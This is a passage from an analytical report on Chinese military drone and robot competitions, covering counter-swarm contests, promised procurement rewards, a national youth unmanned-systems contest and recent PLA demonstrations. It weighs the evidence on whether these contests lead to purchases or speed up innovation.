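Chinese specialists also had practical reasons to worry about defence. In January 2018, Russian forces in Syria detected 13 small drones heading for their bases. They took over six by radio and shot down the other seven, according to Duan and colleagues, who treated this as a real case of defence against a swarm. They did not indicate that the drones shared information, so under the stricter definition this may not have been a swarm. A larger attack could overwhelm such a defence. Ditter cited a 2022 Chinese article on simulations at the US Naval Postgraduate School, in which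 eight drones attacked a destroyer with the Aegis air-defence system and an average of 2.8 got through. The article concluded that swarms could attack warships. Ditter also found Chinese writers worried about protecting the PLA's own warships, a problem that would be especially acute in an invasion of Taiwan.

Two contests from 2023 dealt with countering drone swarms. CSET summarised the notices from machine translations, so their exact wording is uncertain. The organisers of "Yuanrong Qihang-2023A" said that counter-swarm systems had low autonomy and intelligence, handled many simultaneous targets poorly, and responded slowly. CSET reads this as an admission about the PLA's own equipment, which is plausible, but the translated sentence is about counter-swarm systems in general.

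The three weaknesses make one another worse. For example, a defence that needs 10 seconds to detect, identify and stop each drone could stop only six from a swarm that crosses the defended area in 60 seconds. If 20 arrived together, 14 would get through. Handling two targets at a time or halving the time per target would raise the total to 12, and the defence would need both improvements to stop all 20. If a person has to approve each step, their reaction time limits how far the 10 seconds can fall, which is probably why the organisers put autonomy on the same list.

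The other contest, "Game of Huashan-2023", set small swarms against hostile targets in four live tasks: precision strike, route intercept, cooperative encirclement and a face-to-face duel. The duel was a demonstration event, so it may not have counted towards the ranking. The organisers argued that traditional defences cost too much to use against a massed swarm, and wanted to "counter intelligence with intelligence". They planned to judge how well the swarms coordinated strikes on still and moving targets, adapted to a changing opponent and defended a key site.

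Encirclement shows why the organizers asked for strategies based on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what an opponent does. A single drone chasing an equally fast one from behind will never catch it. Several drones can do better by closing off its escape routes. The best position for each drone depends on where the target will turn, but the target will turn towards whichever gap they leave. The software therefore has to choose moves that still work after the opponent's best reply.

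According to CSET's summary, the algorithms in this contest used only real-time target position data. If that means the organisers supplied the positions, they had removed the hardest part of the 2018 search task, which was finding the targets and telling them from decoys. A team could then do very well at Huashan with drones that could not detect an enemy. Supplying the positions is a reasonable way to test decision-making alone, but a working defence also needs detection. The Huashan tasks cover only part of counter-swarm warfare, which Ditter found that Chinese authors divide into four functions: detection, "soft kill" (such as jamming), physical destruction and camouflage.

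The two contests may be connected. The key technologies in the Yuanrong Qihang notice were swarm confrontation games and "information countermeasures" for small swarms, and the title of the Huashan rules contains almost the same phrase. CSET lists the contests separately and names no host for either.

It is also uncertain how new this interest was in 2023, since CSET's survey goes back no further and the Commission had already run its counter-drone challenge in 2018. The spread of such events is better evidence of growing interest. CSET's list from news reports includes a "Counter Uncrewed Supremacy" competition for inventors, whose name matches Unmanned Vanguard's, though it is unclear whether the same bodies run both.

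More than 200 student teams from 106 universities competed in Shanghai in October 2025 in the final of the first national youth contest in unmanned systems, according to DroneXL (2025). The 2026 rules for the second edition include an event in which teams design a ground vehicle to detect, lock on to and intercept a low-flying swarm, with scores based on hits and time. Contestants operate the vehicle themselves, as they do the aircraft in the fibre-optic event, so a team can win without demonstrating any autonomy.

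## From competition to procurement, training and use

### What the organisers offer winners

A month before the first Unmanned Vanguard in 2018, the Global Times reported that Air Force projects would give priority to the winning technology, though in the headline the newspaper wrote only that the military might adopt it. The article mentions no budget, quantity or deadline, so the Air Force could have kept the promise just by paying a team for another year of research.

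The second Unmanned Platform 3D Cross-Domain Collaboration Challenge, planned for 2025, was for groups of unmanned machines that work together in the air, on the water and under it. In a notice that CSET collected, the organisers said they would develop promising technology further in a research project during the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) and give advanced equipment priority in fast-track purchasing.

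These rewards suit different entrants. In one task, landing a drone on a moving ground vehicle, a university team with good landing software would get more development work, while a company with a finished drone might get an order. Teams in the underwater track might have had nothing to sell, because that track relied on simulation. The notice was preliminary and CSET gives no results, so it is unclear whether the organisers kept to these terms.

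CSET also found Chinese news reports that winners of flight trials for ultra-low-cost drones "may enter procurement lists". This offer is the closest of the three to an ordinary purchase, because the trials compare finished products on value for money. But being listed normally makes a company eligible to sell without guaranteeing any orders.

The US military has made a firmer commitment in its current drone contest. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, reported that the Defense Department planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the top performers. As CSET and the Global Times describe them, none of the Chinese offers includes a number.

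### No winner traced to a contract

CSET's survey and the Chinese press reports on these contests mention no winner or entrant that got a contract as a result, and no contest machine that entered service. Few of these sources name winners. One exception is the Navy's third "Golden Dolphin" contest, for electronic and underwater-acoustic algorithms, won by a company called EXCERA and a research institute of a Xi'an university. CSET does not report what happened to their work afterwards. The only suppliers it connects to a purchase were bidding to build a platform for an artificial-intelligence contest, and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences came first.

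The lack of a trace is weak evidence that the PLA bought nothing. Military buyers often identify themselves only by phrases such as "a certain unit", and CSET's documents are a small fraction of the total. Software is especially hard to trace. If a state arms firm licensed a university's target-recognition program and put it in a larger system, the purchase notice would probably name only the firm. Still, organisers who want more entrants have good reason to publicise a sale, so it is a little surprising that no example has turned up in the press in the eight years since the Air Force's promise.

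A contract with a former entrant would not by itself prove that a competition led to the purchase. Norinco supplied the Army's tanks and artillery long before it entered a walking robot in 2016, and the Army would have kept buying from it without any contest. An order for the same machine or software that had competed would be better evidence, especially if the company had never sold to the military before.

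### Contests that could change the rules

A contest can also affect what units use if the organisers turn its lessons into standards. In June 2026 the CMC's equipment and training departments held Bee Shadow 2026 (蜂影2026), the first PLA-wide contest in small drones, in Shijiazhuang. Li and Xie (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua, in *"蜂影2026"全军首届小微无人机创新运用挑战赛开赛*, that the 69 teams came from serving units. Soldiers assembled drones against the clock, repaired them, flew them low through obstacles and linked them into networks, so the contest mainly tested how they handled equipment. The organisers could learn which drones soldiers struggled to repair or connect, which they could not learn from a contest among university teams.

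At the close, the two departments promised technical standards and new rules on training and equipment management, according to Li and Xie's second report. The equipment department's standards could determine which drones a unit may buy. Xinhua gave no date for the standards.

The Air Force has a similar plan for defences against drones. Its second "Counter Uncrewed Supremacy" contest, in October 2025, drew 109 teams from military and civilian research bodies, according to China Central Television (CCTV) in *前方高能!无人机蜂群与突击战车"组队"出击* (2025). In the live test, teams connected their equipment to the organisers' data and tried to stop target drones. Zhang Shuang of the Air Force Engineering University said the hosts would keep updating the standards for such tests. Updated standards would give later entrants a more consistent test, even if the Air Force never buys a winning system.

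### The youth competition

The National Youth Intelligent Unmanned Systems Application Competition, the student contest with the fibre-optic event, is growing quickly. PLA Daily reported that its September 2026 final drew 1,584 students in 339 teams from 157 institutions. A year earlier, there were about 200 teams from 106 universities.

Two professional societies, one for aeronautics and one for ordnance, hosted the 2025 contest. The political office of the CMC's mobilisation branch was only one of several guiding bodies, alongside offices of the propaganda department and the education ministry. DroneXL overstated the military's role when it wrote that the branch organised the contest together with aeronautics and ordnance groups. In 2026 the political office of the Shanghai Garrison joined the local organisers, Guangming Daily reported. Political offices in the PLA handle education and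 morale and do not buy weapons.

The contest itself has no purchasing route, though its rules don't prevent the PLA from approaching a team later. Under the 2026 rules, the prizes are medals and certificates, and every team in the final gets an award because the shares for each grade add up to 100 percent. Under the 2025 rules from the Chinese Society of Aeronautics and Astronautics, entrants kept the rights to their designs but licensed the hosts to use the work for publicity, exhibitions and teaching. Their universities had to certify that the work contained no state secrets.

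The contest's main contribution is therefore likely to be people. PLA Daily reported that three members of a boat team from Shandong Transport Vocational College would join the armed forces after graduating. They were already on a programme that trains non-commissioned officers, so the contest gave them practice but did not recruit them. A teacher from a Chengdu aviation college told China Youth Daily that most of its graduates join state-owned enterprises or firms that make and operate low-altitude aircraft. Some of the state-owned enterprises may be arms makers. Nobody has published figures on how many finalists go into defence work, and DroneXL's suggestion that the best of them probably get direct recruitment offers is a guess.

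The tasks students practise have changed. The 2025 final included a race for a "swarm" of three ground vehicles, each with its own driver. In the counter-swarm event, students steered a vehicle towards a "swarm" of seven targets, three of which slid along rails at 1 to 3 metres per second, and fired water pellets. For 2026, the organisers dropped the race and made the existing transport event harder by requiring the ground vehicle to deliver and unload its cargo by itself. They also added an event in which a boat has to get through a channel and intercept a target without a person steering.

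PLA Daily listed a third event, a fight between mixed air and ground teams, among those that emphasise autonomy. But the same article opens with a student in that event driving a vehicle with a joystick after a teammate has found the target by drone. The shift towards autonomy is therefore doubtful in this event, although it is real in the rules for the transport and boat events.

One of the experts involved told PLA Daily that many teams in 2025 had bought commercial machines and modified them slightly, and that teams without their own technology now struggled even to finish. A team from Jiangxi, for example, won a third prize in the 2025 fibre-optic event with a machine assembled from parts bought online, according to China Youth Daily's *AI赛场淬炼青年志* (2026). It returned a year later with its own design, which could take off within five seconds, and won a first prize. The team admitted that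 it had neglected flying practice because it had spent so much time on the equipment.

Other teams were less advanced. Northwestern Polytechnical University's entrants still bought their parts online in 2026 and held their drones together with clear tape. A police college team discovered the day before the event that its vehicle was too weak, so it bought a new chassis in Shanghai and worked until 4 a.m. Its launcher then burned out at the venue, but the team repaired it and competed. Such work gives future engineers useful experience, but it is far from producing a weapon that a unit could use.

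### What the PLA has shown since

Since August 2025 Chinese state media have shown several machines that resemble those in the contests.

| Date and event | Machines | Reported control | Similar contest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 83rd Group Army drill | Ground robots with rocket launchers | Remote control | Reconnaissance and search in a town |
| September 2025, Beijing parade | Wheeled, tracked and four-legged robots | Remote control and autonomous action both claimed | Several Crossing Obstacles tasks |
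| January 2026, NUDT swarm test | More than 200 fixed-wing drones | Autonomy claimed, with one person in control | Search and attack at Unmanned Vanguard |

The clearest case is the drill in which soldiers of the 83rd Group Army used video goggles and hand controllers to steer armed robots through a mock built-up area, alongside infantry and armoured vehicles. Army Recognition's *China tests FPV controlled ground drones with rocket launchers* (2025) describes footage of the drill, which came from CCTV via a social media account. Like the students in the fibre-optic event, the soldiers had to pilot a machine through its camera. Army Recognition suggested that this simple approach might be ready for combat sooner because it avoids the problems other countries have had with autonomy. If so, the PLA may field armed robots in large numbers without solving the tasks that Crossing Obstacles sets.

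The parade included ground robots for reconnaissance and strike, for mine clearance and for squad support. Fan and Liang credited the formation with remote control, autonomous action and flexible grouping, but did not specify which robots had which abilities, and a parade cannot test any of them. They also reported that the PLA had already used some types, including "robot wolves", in training and in exercises with foreign forces, which is better evidence of use than the parade, though not of autonomy.

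The January 2026 report contains the largest claim, that one soldier controlled more than 200 drones launched from several vehicles in a test by NUDT. CCTV broadcast the test, and Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) relayed the South China Morning Post's account of it. An NUDT researcher said that each drone carried its own algorithm and coordinated tasks with the others, with some scouting while others acted as decoys or attacked, and that the drones could replan their routes and continue searching under jamming.

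CETC had already flown 200 drones in May 2018, so the operator's workload matters more here than the number of drones. If the soldier needed three seconds to instruct each drone, a single round of instructions would take ten minutes. The drones must therefore have done most of the flying without individual orders. They may have divided the work among themselves, as NUDT said, or followed routes and roles assigned before take-off. To tell which, an observer would have to change the targets or remove some drones during the flight and see whether the others adjusted. Rediff's account doesn't mention such a trial.

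None of these resemblances proves that a contest was the cause. NUDT had already flown about 20 drones on a reconnaissance mission in January 2018, five months before the first Unmanned Vanguard contest, so its swarm research did not begin there. For ground robots, the Army sets the contest tasks and also decides what equipment it needs. If it wants robots for fighting in towns, it will put town search in a contest and order such robots from its usual suppliers. The contest tasks and the purchases will then look alike even if the contest had no effect.

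Some units also build their own machines. CCTV's October 2025 report described a division in Xinjiang with a workshop where soldiers design drones, 3D-print them and test them in exercises. Those drones can reach the troops without a contest or a conventional supplier.

### Do the contests speed up innovation?

The strongest argument for the contests is that they help with testing. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, CSET examined 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. Many of these experts feared the PLA was behind the US military in fielding artificial intelligence, and complained of weak standards and poor testing and evaluation. A contest puts many systems through the same test, and the Air Force plans to refine its counter-drone tests with each edition. Contests also attract many entrants. The Air Force's contest for air-combat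 algorithms drew 306 teams, including private companies, whereas the PLA usually relies on a few suppliers.

Contests can do much less about the other obstacles the experts listed, which included collecting and managing military data, making high-end sensors, securing networks and keeping communications working in a major war. The experts also worried that untrustworthy systems could hit friendly forces or civilians. A few runs over a prepared course, with a known list of tasks, are weak evidence of how a system will behave in a situation nobody planned for.

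A unit's own trial can be much tougher. *Clean, Intelligent and Information-Based* (2026), from the Indian research institution Takshashila, summarises a PLA Daily article of 20 April 2026 about a deputy brigade commander of the 82nd Group Army who tested unmanned mine-clearing equipment. The manufacturer had expected flat ground, but the commander chose a site with barbed wire, trenches and tetrahedral obstacles. The equipment had trouble communicating in complex terrain and coordinating with crewed vehicles. When the test went badly, a company technician quietly asked the commander to be more lenient. The commander refused, arguing that lower standards could get soldiers killed.

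The technical problems are probably real. PLA Daily had reason to publish a story about an honest officer during an anti-corruption campaign, but little to gain by inventing a failure of Chinese equipment. There is no sign that this robot had ever been in a contest. But the Army had been running Crossing Obstacles for ten years, and a company still brought it a robot that was unready for obstacles. Either this manufacturer had not learned the lessons of the contests, or the contests had been too easy to provide them.

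*Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports on a September 2026 article by a research institute of CETC, the parent company of a contest organiser. The institute wrote that many people are too easily impressed by hundreds of drones flying together. It complained of overlapping projects and hype in the drone-swarm industry, and called for unified standards, more frequent demonstrations and realistic drills. CETC sells swarm technology, and unified standards might favour large firms like itself. But the institute also admitted that, while swarms of identical drones worked well, mixed groups of air, ground and sea machines still coordinated poorly, and that swarms had trouble detecting small targets against a cluttered background.

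The 2025 cross-domain challenge targeted the first of those gaps. Its organisers chose a problem that the industry had not solved, which is evidence against the view that the contests are only for show. That evidence would be stronger if they published how many teams landed a drone on the moving vehicle.
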